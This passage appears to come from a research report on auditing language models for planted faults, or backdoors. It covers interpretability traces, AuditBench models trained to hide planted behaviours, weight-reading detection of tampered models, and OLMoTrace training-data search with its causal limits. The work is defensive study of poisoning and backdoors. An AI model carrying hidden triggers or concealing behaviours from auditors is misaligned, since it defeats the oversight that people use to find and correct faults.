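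Ordinary training, which covers many subjects, left much weaker traces, and the kind that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no readable trace. Adding unrelated text to the narrow data also weakened the trace, even with only one unrelated document for every ten narrow ones. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade never rose above 2. The added text also made the models learn the false facts less well, but this effect was much milder in the other two models than in a small Llama model, so it probably doesn't fully explain the weaker traces.

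Planted faults of this kind are therefore probably easier to find from a model's internal activity than faults that arise in ordinary training. This fits AuditBench's results, where half of the conversations used to plant behaviours were ordinary ones, and tools that read or changed internal activity hardly helped with the models trained on them. But AuditBench also trained its models to hide the planted behaviours, which makes them harder to find, whereas nobody trained V3.1 to hide 极. Success rates on planted faults could therefore overstate or understate how often the same methods would work on the public cases.

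Perplexity's R1 1776 would be a good public model for trying the comparison, because its retraining was narrow and the original R1 is also available. The method is less likely to reveal how DeepSeek taught R1 to censor its answers, because the censorship examples were probably a small part of much broader training.

Language models can also look for tampering by reading another model's weights as plain text. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pairs of language models with only 190 million parameters each. GPT-6 Astra often picked out the tampered model in a pair, but it never found the phrase that triggered the planted fault.

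### Searching public training data

With a fully open model, investigators can also search the text that it learned from. The Allen Institute for AI has published all the training data for its OLMo models, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches it for passages that match a model's answer. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the data comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including all of its post-training data. The search has four main steps:

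1. The tool finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data. An index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order makes this fast.
2. It keeps the most distinctive passages. To do this, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and selects those with the lowest result. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, or 23 passages for an answer of 458 tokens.
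3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording matches the prompt and the whole answer.

The most demanding part of this process takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer. In one example, OLMo solved a math competition problem. One line of its calculation showed that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the tool found that line word for word in the post-training data.

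This kind of access would have helped in several of the public cases. If DeepSeek had published V3.1's training data, outsiders could have counted how often 极 appeared in the middle of code and checked whether long lists ended with 极长, as Huang suspected. They could also have seen whether these examples came from pretraining or post-training. With M2's data, users could have counted for themselves how many samples contained 嘉祺.

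But a matching passage does not prove that the model learned its answer from that passage. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents as having a causal effect on the answer. OLMo may have worked out the number 210 from the general formula, which must appear in many other documents. Even if it memorized the line, it may have done so from a copy the tool did not display.

Proof of cause requires a comparison with a model that never saw the passage. If $y$ is the answer and $d$ is the document, the effect of the document is

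$$\Delta_d = \log p_{\text{with } d}(y) - \log p_{\text{without } d}(y)$$

where the two probabilities come from models that had otherwise identical training. The effect of any one document can be close to zero even if the data did teach the model the answer. If ten documents contain the same line, for instance, removing one leaves nine others to learn from. Researchers would have to remove all ten together, along with any close paraphrases.

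The absence of a match is not proof either, because OLMoTrace looks only for exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke up a passage that would otherwise have matched. For excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than another method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked.

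Retraining OLMo from scratch to test one suspected passage would be extremely expensive. If the passage is in the post-training data, researchers can start from the model as it was before post-training and repeat only that stage, which uses 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the total. They would need several runs with the passage and several without it, because two runs on the same data can produce different models. If the fault appeared only in the runs with the passage, that would be strong evidence that the passage had caused the fault.
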